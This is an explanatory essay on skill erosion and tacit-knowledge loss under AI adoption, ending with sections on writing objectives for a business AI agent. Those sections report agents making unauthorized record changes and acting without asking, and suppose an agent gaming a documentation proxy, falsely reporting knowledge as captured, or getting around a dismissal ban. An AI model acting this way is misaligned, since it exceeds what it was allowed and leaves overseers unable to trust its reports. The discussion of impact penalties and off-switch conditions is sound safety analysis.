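Better AI can make it harder for workers to maintain their skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who have to take over when AI fails and who learn partly from those failures. Its formulas imply that, if skill builds and erodes at equal rates, workers must stay involved in 83 percent of the work to keep their skill when the AI fails one time in five. When it fails one time in 20, they must stay involved in 95 percent. A company that relies on AI for ordinary faults and people for rare ones may therefore need to schedule practice.

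A company that finds it has gone too far in adopting AI may not be able to return to how it worked before by reversing the decision. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a temporary period of cheap AI can leave a population dependent on it after the price goes back up, because people have lost the skill to work without it.

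### Where new experts come from

Payroll records suggest that employers are so far keeping experienced people and hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly data on 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the shortfall among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than more departures.

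Brynjolfsson and colleagues also rated occupations by how much they rely on codified and tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge by formal education and standardized subjects such as law, and tacit knowledge by required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

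This is consistent with AI replacing what people learn from books and complementing what they learn on the job. But after controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, only the pattern for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant, not the one for codified knowledge. Some of the divergence between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the divergence is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused any of it.

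If AI is the cause, companies are protecting the tacit knowledge they have while reducing the number of people who could acquire it. To see where this could lead, Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm where junior employees do codified tasks and senior employees do tacit ones. Catrinescu assumes that people develop tacit skill only by practicing without AI on work that matters, and that using AI for such work displaces this practice.

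The results below come from a simulation, not from a real firm. In the main version, the firm captures none of its senior staff's judgment, and only the supplier's AI improves.

| Simulated result | Main version |
|---|---|
| Year in which the firm has fewer seniors than it needs | 2032 |
| Rate of training new seniors in 2035, compared with 2022 | 36% |
| Wage bill in 2035, compared with 2022 | 21% lower |
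| Share of the firm's work lost for want of seniors | 1.5% in 2035, 9% in 2050 |

Most of the fall in training comes from juniors delegating their work to AI, not from a shortage of difficult tasks to learn on. Giving juniors a fifth of the difficult work to do without AI raises the training rate to 59 percent of its 2022 level. In the simulation, the firm then loses about 4 percent of its work every year because juniors do these tasks less well, so a manager judged on this year's output has little reason to make the change.

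The dates deserve little weight. Catrinescu had to assume how much tacit work is specific to one firm and how fast AI learns the rest, because no published data establish either. The model also implies that firms needed 17 to 31 percent fewer senior employees by mid-2026, but the payroll data show senior employment flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms keeping people they don't strictly need.

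The central assumption, that juniors need unaided practice, may also be too strong. A junior who uses AI but is held responsible for its mistakes might learn when not to trust it. Catrinescu leaves open whether this could replace unaided practice. Employers can also respond by hiring more juniors. IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure a supply of future senior staff.

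AI suppliers face a version of the same problem. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, whose answers helped train early language models. By July 2026 they were posting about 1,400. The decline began before language models and then accelerated as programmers asked AI instead. Models may no longer need the site, because they can practice on problems they generate themselves where answers are easy to check, as in much of programming. Catrinescu thinks such practice doesn't work for judgments with slow or ambiguous feedback. A test bench can show within minutes whether a repair worked, but a customer may not decide to leave until a year later.

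### What the depot could capture, and when

Applied to the depot's unrecorded knowledge, this evidence suggests the following.

| Knowledge | How AI could take it over | When to capture it | Who would keep it current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask about a rare fault | Agent memory of who solved what | While colleagues still consult one another | The technicians, through ordinary use |
| Faults the standard test misses | A skill file, plus corrected diagnoses | As faults occur, before anyone expects a cut | Someone who still diagnoses faults unaided |
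| The sound of a part about to fail | A model trained on recordings she has labeled | Over enough failures to provide examples | Someone who can compare the alerts with the actual parts |
| When a repair is good enough for a customer | In part, from ratings and corrections | Over years, as customers react | People who deal with those customers |
| Why the test bench has an extra bracket | One written note | Any time before the person who fitted it leaves | Nobody, until the bench changes |

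A few well-planned interviews might capture much of the relational knowledge, such as the missed faults and the reason for the bracket. A trained model may learn to recognize the sound of a failing part, which a skill file cannot convey. The standard for a good repair is the hardest to capture. A model can learn what customers accepted last year, but their expectations will change, and the model will adjust only if someone notices the change and corrects it.

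Captured knowledge also becomes obsolete as equipment changes. Suppose a tool at first avoids 60 percent of the loss the veteran would have prevented, so dismissing her saves money. If 3 percent of the tool's knowledge goes out of date each year, the rate at which tasks change in Catrinescu's main simulation, the share of loss avoided falls to the break-even level of 44 percent after about ten years. At 10 percent a year, the drop takes about three years.

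To keep the tool above that level, the company needs someone who handles some faults without it, sees how the repairs turn out and has the authority to correct the tool. This could be the veteran or a younger technician who has worked beside her long enough to recognize when the tool is wrong, and whose manager counts the time spent correcting it as work.

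## Whether the loss can be detected before the cut

Before dismissing the repair depot's veteran, head office could try to find out which employees hold knowledge the depot depends on, what that knowledge is, and how much harm losing it would do. Existing methods are fairly good at finding the people, and interviews can bring out some of what they know. There is very little evidence that any method can predict the harm.

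### Truck factors

Software teams have unusually good records for detecting this loss in advance, because their version-control systems log every change to a program and who made it. Researchers use these records to estimate a project's *truck factor*, the smallest number of people who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, for the project to stall.

One of the best-tested algorithms comes from *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), by Guilherme Avelino and colleagues. As *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) describes it, the algorithm identifies the experts on each file from who created it and who has changed it most. It then removes the developer who is an expert on the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no expert. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

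Suppose a project has ten files. Ana is the only expert on four of them, Ben on two and Cy on two, and Ana and Ben share the last two. The algorithm removes Ana first, which leaves four files without an expert. Removing Ben as well raises the number to eight, so the truck factor is 2.

Avelino's team checked the estimates by surveying developers, which shows whether developers recognize the people on the list but not what happens when those people leave. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing that. It examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 57 percent of which had a truck factor of 1. In 315 projects, everyone the algorithm had identified eventually left. Of these, 128 (41 percent) recovered, meaning that at least one new developer, and usually only one, became a main author.

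The other 59 percent of projects were not necessarily harmed. Developers may leave because the program is finished or because its users have moved to something better, and a program can go on working without a main author. A stronger test would compare these projects with others that lost as many developers, none of whom the algorithm had identified. Avelino and colleagues also surveyed 33 of the developers who took over. The main obstacles they reported were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the code, not missing knowledge, but the survey did not include people who had tried to take over and failed.

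The algorithm's accuracy also depends on how it measures expertise. *Knowledge Islands* (2024), a tool that shows how concentrated a project's knowledge is, uses a different measure that made the estimates more accurate in an earlier study. Any measure based on authorship is less reliable when AI writes the code, because a developer can submit a file without learning how it works.

### Simulated departures at Chrome and Avaya

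Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, used similar records from Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya to estimate how much knowledge a project could lose at once. They attributed each line of code to the last person who changed it, and counted a file as abandoned once at least 90 percent of its lines were attributed to people who had left.

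They then borrowed two measures from finance. *Knowledge at risk* is the number of abandoned files that a project exceeds in only 5 percent of quarters, and *expected shortfall* is the average number in those worst quarters. Nassif and Robillard (2017), in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. The table shows some results from both studies, in files abandoned per quarter.

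| Project | Quarters studied | Average | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya (Rigby and colleagues) | 8 | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chrome (Rigby and colleagues) | 17 | 194 | 444 | 709 |
| Chromium (Nassif and Robillard) | 22 | 268 | 682 | 700 |
| Linux (Nassif and Robillard) | 27 | 297 | 577 | 1,218 |
| Kodi, a media player (Nassif and Robillard) | 18 | 134 | 397 | 1,069 |

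Losses come in bursts. Kodi lost about eight times as many files in its worst quarters as in an average one, so a manager who planned for the average would be unprepared. The exact figures for bad quarters are uncertain, however. Avaya's data cover only eight quarters, and the worst five percent of those is less than one quarter, so its figures come from a curve fitted to very few points.

Rigby and colleagues simulated other departures by keeping the real record of who knew which files and choosing who left at random, a thousand times for each quarter. The random departures generally did more damage than the real ones. Nassif and Robillard found the same in every project except Linux. Random departures may do more damage because the most heavily involved developers are the least likely to leave in practice. A forecast based on random departures therefore tends to exaggerate the loss from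 ordinary turnover.

Managers choose who goes in a layoff, so this reassurance may not apply. But they know the names in advance, so a company could run the calculation on its layoff list and check whether losing those people would leave more files abandoned than losing most random groups of the same size.

Rigby and colleagues also tried to predict who would take over each abandoned file, and were right 48 percent of the time at Avaya and 34 percent at Chrome. They estimate that having successors in place reduces the expected loss by up to 15 percent. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, Wilson (2021) reports that 81 percent of the developers who took over files at Avaya, and 54 percent at Chrome, had at least a year's experience on the project. A cut aimed at long-serving staff would therefore also remove many of the likely successors.

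An abandoned file is a sign of lost knowledge, but it may do no harm. In seven of the eight projects Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more. Some of these files may cause problems later, but others may keep working as they are.

Studies disagree about whether turnover harms software quality. Nassif and Robillard cite research by Foucault and colleagues, who found lower quality when people joined or left a project but no significant link between quality and moves within the project. *The impact of knowledge loss on software projects*, a dissertation, found that in Chrome, more departures and more arrivals were both associated with fewer defects after release. Nassif and Robillard doubt that models of this kind can reliably predict rare events or their consequences.

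### Maps of who asks whom for help

Code histories miss people who help without changing code, such as reviewers. The depot's repair records also omit the veteran's advice, so anyone calculating a truck factor from them would count her colleagues as the experts.

A company can find the employees whose knowledge others depend on by mapping who asks whom for help. It asks each employee whom they consulted in the past month, or gets the same information from messages and calls. It then counts how many people consult each employee and checks whether those people have anyone else to ask.

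Suppose 12 of the other 19 technicians name the veteran as someone they ask for advice. If nine of them can also name someone else who answers the same kind of question, dismissing her leaves only three without an adviser, so the raw count of 12 would exaggerate the loss. The count could also understate the loss, because one question about a rare fault may be worth more to the depot than a hundred about routine repairs, and either would appear on a map as a single link.

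Such maps have ordinary errors too. Employees forget whom they asked, or name their manager to be polite, and message logs don't include conversations in person. A map based on one month of data also omits anyone whose help nobody needed that month.

People also adapt after a cut, as the remaining staff did at the IT company Aalbers and Smit studied. A map drawn before the cut cannot show the new links they will form. The study did not cover the company's performance, so it does not show whether losing a much-consulted person does more damage than losing anyone else.

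### The Tennessee Valley Authority's scores

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public power company in the United States with about 12,000 employees, has one of the best-documented systems for finding knowledge at risk. The system began in 1999, when the company expected to lose 30 to 40 percent of its workforce within five years, mostly to retirement.

Each position receives two ratings from 1 to 5, on scales that Boyles (2006), in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*, sets out in full:

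| Rating | Retirement factor: when the employee is likely to retire | Position risk factor: how hard the employee would be to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This fiscal year or next | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3–5 years to train; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third fiscal year | Critical knowledge, partly documented or duplicated elsewhere; 2–4 years to train |
| 3 | Fourth fiscal year | Important knowledge, documented or shared with colleagues; 1–2 years to train |
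| 2 | Fifth fiscal year | Clear procedures exist; less than a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth fiscal year or later | Common skills that outside recruits already have |

TVA multiplies the two ratings, and a score of 20 or more calls for immediate action. Interviewers then ask the employee and the supervisor what the job involves that nobody has written down. For example, they ask what the employee would tell a replacement if they had only a day together, and which sounds or readings seem to signal a fault but are routine. TVA rates each piece of knowledge for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, and multiplies those ratings to decide what to save.

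TVA's *Knowledge Retention* describes a steamfitter foreman, whom it calls Byron, who could judge the corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a particular wrench and listening. TVA had him coach several colleagues and filmed him at work. Plant managers also worried about losing a systems engineer called Ron, but closer study showed that two or three other engineers knew each of his systems nearly as well. By 2006, the human resources department had concluded that less knowledge was at risk than it had thought.

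Cases like Ron's show that the interviews can correct a manager's first impression, but not whether the scores predict losses, because TVA does not report what happened after Ron left. In Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009), a program manager credits the effort with shortening the training of new employees, but does not compare the results with those at similar plants without it.

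Auditors have checked only one part against events, TVA's forecasts of retirement dates. About 80 percent of employees told the company when they planned to retire, and TVA assumed that the rest would go at 56. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Review of TVA's Succession Planning* (2006) found that 64 percent of those who retired in fiscal year 2005 left earlier than expected. By the time of the Inspector General's 2013 review of the same title, the company had a new model that it said was 92 percent accurate on overall attrition. Overall accuracy is of limited use for protecting knowledge, because a forecast that ten engineers will retire is accurate if any ten do, even if they are not the ten who were expected to. TVA was still working on predictions for individuals.

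A company planning staff cuts would have to change the formula. The depot's veteran might get the top rating of 5 for position risk, but if she does not plan to retire for ten years, her retirement factor is 1 and her total is 5, which puts her in the lowest priority group. If head office intends to dismiss her next month, the time factor should be 5 and the total 25. Everyone on a layoff list would get the same time factor of 5, so their totals would differ only by position risk, which is one manager's opinion.

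In a guide it later updated as *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that nuclear plants use the Tennessee Valley Authority's approach. The agency reports that the method has been useful at several plants, but describes its guidance as expert opinion.

### Trial absences

A company can also send an employee away for a while, have her colleagues manage without calling her, and record which jobs stop, which take longer, and which questions people save for her return. Unlike an interview, this doesn't require anyone to know in advance what she knows.

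Organizations can already learn from unplanned absences, such as the strikes that barely raised the cost of building two airliners. Long absences are also common in open-source software. Avelino and colleagues found that about 18 percent of the core developers in their data had stopped contributing for more than a year and then returned. Researchers could check whether projects suffered more when the truck-factor algorithm had rated the absent developer as essential. This would test truck factors better than permanent departures do, because a developer who returned evidently had not given up on the project.

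A trial absence is a weak test because it is short. The depot's rare fault has about a 1.8 percent chance of appearing in any given month, and only about a 5 percent chance of appearing even in a three-month absence. Colleagues can also postpone difficult work until she is back, which makes a short absence look less harmful than a permanent one would be.

The depot could avoid waiting by planting a known defect in a machine and giving the machine to the other technicians while the veteran is away. Within a day or two, head office would know whether they can find it. This works only for faults that somebody thinks of planting, and the veteran is the person most likely to think of them.

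### Santander's protocol for automation decisions

The newest scoring method comes from a research lab at the Spanish bank Santander. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes the Protocol for Human Preservation in AI-Optimized Organizations (PHP-AIO), which a company applies to a role before deciding whether to automate it. If automation promises a net benefit of at least 15 percent, the company gives the role separate scores from 0 to 1 for lost tacit knowledge, reduced resilience, regulatory exposure and damage to trust. A score of 0.70 or more for tacit knowledge means that the company should keep a person in the role.

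The formula is

tacit knowledge erosion = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality.

| Part of the formula | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Codifiability | Need for expert judgment (40%), share of cases that are exceptions (30%), level of documentation (30%) |
| Irreversibility | Years of experience required (40%), months of training (40%), whether only a few people have the knowledge (20%) |
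| Criticality | Severity of an error (60%), number of tasks that depend on the role (40%) |

In one worked example, a senior role requires five years of experience and a high degree of expert judgment, and errors have a high impact. Its codifiability is 0.41, its irreversibility 0.44 and its criticality 0.64, which gives a tacit knowledge score of 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.56. Because this is below 0.70, tacit knowledge alone would not protect the job from being cut. A final check on the weighted average of all four risks could still require human supervision, but only if the other three risks averaged about 0.62 or more.

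The lab's own experts chose the weights and thresholds by judgment, with financial services in mind. Several inputs are ratings from 1 to 5, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have not measured how often two assessors would agree on them. They show that the outcomes of their four main examples would stay the same if the thresholds rose by 14 percent, but this does not test whether those outcomes are right. They are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet.

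Some problems are clear from the formula alone. The score changes by only about 0.03 depending on whether a few people or many hold the knowledge, which is what a truck factor is meant to measure. Rare exceptions count for even less. A baffling fault that turned up in one repair out of a hundred would add about 0.001, however much it cost.

For the depot's veteran, a one-point difference in a single rating can decide whether the company keeps her. Suppose her work needs the maximum level of judgment, more than ten years of experience and two years of training. Nobody else knows what she knows, and an error would be critical. No other tasks depend on the role, and exceptions make up 1 percent of cases. If an assessor rates the documentation at 2 out of 5, she scores 0.69 and the role is judged safe to automate. If the assessor rates it at 1, she scores 0.72 and the company keeps her.

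Even that assumes someone assesses her separately. The protocol scores roles, not people, and on paper she has the same role as the other 19 technicians. The protocol may still protect some experts for other reasons. In one of the lab's examples, the staff who respond to system failures score only 0.08 for tacit knowledge but 0.82 for resilience, so the company keeps them.

The protocol also allows for scores to change over time, although its software doesn't do this yet. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that the risk to tacit knowledge grows by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases, so the senior role in their example would reach 0.71 after five years and fail. If the role passed the other checks, the company would automate it now and review the decision in year five, when the people who used to do the work might be gone.

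### What a test is worth at the depot

Detection costs money, so the depot needs to know how much to spend on it. As before, dismissing the veteran saves $100,000 a year but costs an average of $180,000 a year if only she can fix the rare fault. If someone else can fix it, the depot keeps the whole saving.

Suppose head office thinks there is a 30 percent chance that only she can fix the fault. Dismissing her without a test would gain an average of $100,000 − 0.3 × $180,000, or $46,000 a year. With a perfect test, the depot would dismiss her only if someone else could fix the fault. That would gain $100,000 a year in 70 percent of cases, or $70,000 on average, so the test is worth up to $24,000 a year.

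| Chance that only she can fix the fault | Average yearly result of dismissing her untested | Average yearly result with a perfect test | Most the test is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $82,000 | $90,000 | $8,000 |
| 30% | $46,000 | $70,000 | $24,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 60% | −$8,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 90% | −$62,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In the last two rows, keeping her is better for the depot than dismissing her without a test, so the test is valuable because it might show that the cut is safe. A test is worth most when head office is close to undecided, at a chance of about 56 percent.

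An imperfect test is worth much less. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of real dependencies but raises a false alarm in 20 percent of cases where there is none. If there is a 30 percent chance that she is irreplaceable, the average result with the test is $51,200, so the test is worth only $5,200 a year. A test that detected 70 percent and raised false alarms in 30 percent would be worth nothing, because an alarm would raise the chance that she is irreplaceable only to 50 percent, and dismissing her still pays on average at that level.

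By the same reasoning, a one-month trial absence is worth about $440 a year as a test for the rare fault, while a month of her time costs over $8,000. The absence makes sense mainly as a check for more common problems, or when she is going on vacation anyway. A planted fault could be worth close to the full $24,000 a year and might take only a day or two.

The 30 percent is the hardest number to obtain. A truck factor is a number of people, TVA's total is a score out of 25, and Santander's runs from 0 to 1. None of these is a probability or a sum of money. To convert them into either, a company would have to score many positions before people left and then record which departures were expensive. A company with dozens of depots could do that in a few years, but one with a single depot would have to rely on judgment.

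### Unknown dependencies and gamed scores

All these methods can miss a dependency that nobody knows about, such as the impurity in Fogbank. A perfect score for the veteran's known skills would not reveal a habit of hers that happens to prevent some other fault.

The methods are also likely to become less accurate once jobs depend on them. TVA tells employees that it does not use their retirement dates to make decisions about individuals. Even so, according to the 2006 audit, some were uneasy about what management would do with the information, and the human resources department gave this unease as one reason the dates were unreliable. Employees would have far more reason to distort their answers if they knew the answers would decide a layoff, just as workers who fear replacement share less of what they know.

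People who know how the scores are calculated can manipulate them. A programmer can raise her apparent importance by making small changes to many files. Under Santander's formula, an employee whose work has the lowest documentation rating scores about 0.11 higher than one whose work has the highest, which gives employees a reason to write nothing down. A manager who wants the cut can lower the score by rating the documentation generously. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognize that a company could adjust the settings to justify a decision it had already made on cost, so they require a signed record of every change to the weights and thresholds. A generous documentation rating would not appear in that record as a change.

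A planted fault is harder to manipulate than a rating because the other technicians either find it or don't. But neither the veteran, who could pick one that nobody else would find, nor the manager who wants to dismiss her should choose the fault. A technician from another depot could take one from old repair records, and head office could run the test before anyone proposes a cut.

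## How to write the objective of a business agent

A planted fault can show whether anyone else could do the veteran's job, but a business agent scored only on wages and turnaround time has no reason to plant one. It would get the same credit for dismissing her whatever the test showed. Head office can change this by altering what the score includes, restricting what the agent may do, or revising the agent's instructions over time.

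Two earlier versions of the depot help compare these remedies. In the first, the depot divides a fixed budget between measured efficiency and tacit knowledge. It starts with 6 of efficiency and 8 of tacit knowledge, for a total of 14. The best mix is 7.07 of each, for a total of 14.14, but an agent that pursues only efficiency ends with 10 of efficiency and no tacit knowledge. In the second, dismissing the veteran saves $100,000 a year but costs an average of $180,000 a year if only she can diagnose the rare fault. Head office puts the chance of that at 30 percent, so by its estimate dismissing her gains an average of $46,000 a year.

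### Adding knowledge to the score

The most direct remedy is to make the score

efficiency + *w* × knowledge,

where *w* is the weight on knowledge. The agent then stops where the depot has *w* times as much knowledge as efficiency. A weight of 1 gives the best mix, and any weight between 0.75 and 1.33 leaves the company at least as well off as it was at the start. Too much weight does as much harm as too little. At a weight of 2 the agent builds up knowledge the depot doesn't need, and the total falls to 13.42.

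Head office could avoid the abstract scale by charging the agent for the expected cost of rare faults. If there is a 30 percent chance that only the veteran can diagnose them, the charge for dismissing her is 30 percent of $180,000, or $54,000 a year. The agent still dismisses her, because doing so saves $100,000. That is the right decision given what head office knows. If the chance were 60 percent, the charge would be $108,000 and the agent would keep her.

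Either version needs a number for something head office has never measured. If the number comes from staff ratings or a count of documents, it becomes a new proxy, and the agent may find it easier to improve the number than to keep the knowledge. It could, for example, have technicians write hundreds of pages that nobody reads, then report that the veteran's knowledge is fully documented.

### Limits on what the agent may do

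A hard limit rules out an option instead of lowering the agent's score for choosing it. On the efficiency curve, a rule that knowledge must not fall below 6 would leave the company no worse off than at the start. But nobody can enforce that rule without measuring knowledge, so a practical limit has to restrict specific actions. For example, head office might forbid the agent to dismiss anyone without a particular manager's approval.

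Agents do not always respect limits that exist only in their instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change to a record that the user had not authorized. Such changes occurred in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking 38.8 percent of the time, despite instructions to ask. Under a looser standard that counts only changes visible outside the organization, the overall rate of unauthorized changes falls to 7.6 percent.

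In a smaller experiment on 115 of the tasks, a rule requiring the agent to confirm actions before taking them reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models. It also lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Software outside the model can enforce a limit more reliably. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two such guards. Progent gives each action only the access it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to software, lets a tool's supplier label it as destructive, but the label is only advisory. The depot's agent would be safer if it could read the payroll system but could not remove anyone from it.

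Even a perfectly enforced ban on dismissals might not save the veteran's knowledge. The agent could fill her day with routine repairs, so nobody has a chance to consult her, or cut her hours until she resigns. A ban that covered all of this would also stop the agent from making helpful changes. Human approval is more flexible, but a manager who sees only the dashboard will probably approve whatever looks good on it.

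### Impact penalties

An *impact penalty* reduces an agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than its task requires. This is attractive for a business agent because head office does not have to list everything it values. Researchers developed two main versions for simple simulated worlds before language-model agents existed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed the first in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The *reachability* of a situation is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the fewer steps it takes to get there. The agent pays whenever its actions make situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing:

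penalty = average over all situations of max(0, reachability after doing nothing − reachability after the action).

Suppose each day of delay multiplies reachability by 0.9. If the veteran can get a machine with the rare fault working again in two days, that situation has a reachability of 0.81. If her colleagues would need 30 days, dismissing her reduces it to 0.04, and the objective penalizes the agent for the difference.

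Turner and colleagues introduced the other version in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. In the notation of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent's score for an action is

R − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(nothing)).

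R is the ordinary reward, and Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal *i* after either taking the action or doing nothing. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For the depot, the extra goals might be repairing old machines, repairing new ones and training technicians. The depot can now achieve each to a level of 10. Suppose the levels without the veteran would be 1, 10 and 7. The changes add up to 12, and 12 divided by 30 is 0.4. An agent that otherwise counts only the $100,000 saving then keeps the veteran if λ is above $250,000.

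The extra goals do not have to match what the principal wants. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the paper's abstract, even randomly generated goals made agents both cautious and effective. An agent that keeps many options open tends to preserve the ones that turn out to matter.

That result comes from tests in gridworlds, small simulated grids in which an agent can learn what each move makes impossible. A business agent has to predict what the depot could still do without the veteran. If its model of the depot comes from the dashboard, it will predict the loss of one rather slow technician, and the penalty will be close to zero. An impact penalty removes the need to list what matters, but the agent still has to know what its actions affect.

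Measuring impact against doing nothing has drawbacks too. If the veteran plans to retire next year, her knowledge will be lost even if the agent does nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for failing to train a successor. Turner's version also counts both gains and losses in ability, partly so that the agent has no incentive to protect particular abilities. It would therefore penalize the agent for training a second expert.

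Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an ideal impact penalty keeps the agent from changing any unmentioned attribute, and the agent's score values the other attributes as the principal does, any rise in the score is an equal rise in true value. The agent could safely move a wasteful depot from 6 and 6 to 8 and 6. The depot at 6 and 8 has no waste, so the agent could not change it, even to make the small worthwhile move to 7.07 and 7.07.

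### A test on language-model agents

Tests of impact penalties on language-model agents are still rare. Overman and Bayati tried one on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each available action a preference score. Five copies of a smaller model rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty was the total difference between an action's ratings and those of the least harmful action available.

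They did not fix λ in advance. After each step, the system changed it by

0.1 × (violation − target),

so the penalty grew after an avoidable ethical violation and shrank after a harmless step. The table gives the averages for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
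| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The mildest penalty cut violations by about two fifths without detectably lowering reward. Stricter penalties did lower reward, and at the strictest target the agent did only slightly better than one that always played safe. This is encouraging for harms that an overseer can recognize from a description of the action. But "dismiss technician 14" would not look harmful to an overseer who did not know what technician 14 does.

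The automatic adjustment would also eventually lead the agent to dismiss the veteran. While she is employed nothing goes wrong, so with a 5 percent target λ falls by 0.005 at every monthly review. However high λ starts, it eventually becomes too low for the penalty to outweigh her salary. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate of violations and is less suited to very rare disasters.

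### An agent that is unsure what its principal wants

In the approaches so far, the agent treats its objective as final. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the objective as evidence of what the principal wants. The agent asks which true goals could have led someone to write this score, given the situations that person had in mind:

P(true goal | score) ∝ P(score | true goal, situations in mind) × P(true goal).

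The sign ∝ means "is proportional to." In their best-known example, a designer writes a reward for a robot while thinking only of dirt and grass, and the robot then comes across lava. The reward doesn't account for lava because the designer never thought of it, so a cautious robot goes around it.

Suppose the depot's agent begins with a 50 percent chance that head office cares about repairing old equipment. If head office wrote the score with parts orders and work shifts in mind, it would have written the same score whether it cared or not, so the chance stays at 50 percent. But if head office wrote the score specifically to plan layoffs, and would have mentioned old equipment 80 percent of the time if it cared and never if it didn't, the omission lowers the chance to about 17 percent. An agent that knows why head office wrote the objective can therefore judge how much to infer from what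 the objective leaves out.

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine does better by watching the person, asking questions and accepting correction than by acting on its first guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

At the depot, though, the agent can't learn everything it needs from its principal, head office. Head office knows whether it wants to go on repairing old equipment, but not whether anyone except the veteran can do the repairs. If asked, it may give a confident wrong answer, so the agent has to put that question to the technicians.

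The agent also has to treat the omitted value as a possibility. If it is unsure only about how to weigh cost against turnaround time, it will ask careful questions about that tradeoff but still dismiss the veteran.

### Revising the objective at intervals

Companies already change managers' targets from year to year, and they could do the same for an agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, regularly revising an agent's objective guarantees an improvement. At each review, the principal (here, the company) names the attributes where another unit of resources would add the most value. The agent works on these until the next review, when the principal names new ones or switches the agent off.

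At the depot, head office would start with efficiency, which is the more sensitive attribute at 6 and 8. It would stop the agent when the two attributes are equal, near 7.07. This would preserve the small gain that an unsupervised agent would later destroy.

The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- At each review, the principal can tell which attributes are most sensitive. In the model, people see the whole state of the world, including what the score omits.
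- The agent is *efficient*, which means that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for one that counts. If it might simply destroy things, the safest course is to switch it off at once and gain nothing.
- The agent changes little between reviews. If it added three units of efficiency before the first one, the depot would be at 9 and 4.36, worth 13.36, before head office could react.
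- The agent does not interfere with the off switch or with changes to its objective.

A real head office would struggle most with the first condition. It must recognize when a little more of the depot's knowledge would be worth more than a little more efficiency, though it need not put a value on that knowledge. A company that sees only its dashboard cannot recognize this, and the figures will keep improving however often it reviews them. The third condition is also a problem because the proof covers only small steps, and the veteran is one person, so dismissing her is a single large step.

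Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for an agent that can also hold everything else constant. If the principal names the most and least sensitive attributes at each review, and the agent trades one for the other, the process ends at the best possible state. They note that naming these attributes and holding everything else constant are both difficult in practice.

### A weaker reward for measured results

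When a person's job has parts that nobody can measure, a smaller bonus for the measured parts can lead them to put more effort into the rest. This does not carry over directly to an AI agent. Halving every reward does not change which action scores highest, so an agent that only maximizes its score will choose the same action as before.

A weaker reward helps only if something else also influences the agent. Suppose training has given the depot's agent some concern for the company's true value, so that it maximizes

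*b* × efficiency + *v* × (efficiency + knowledge).

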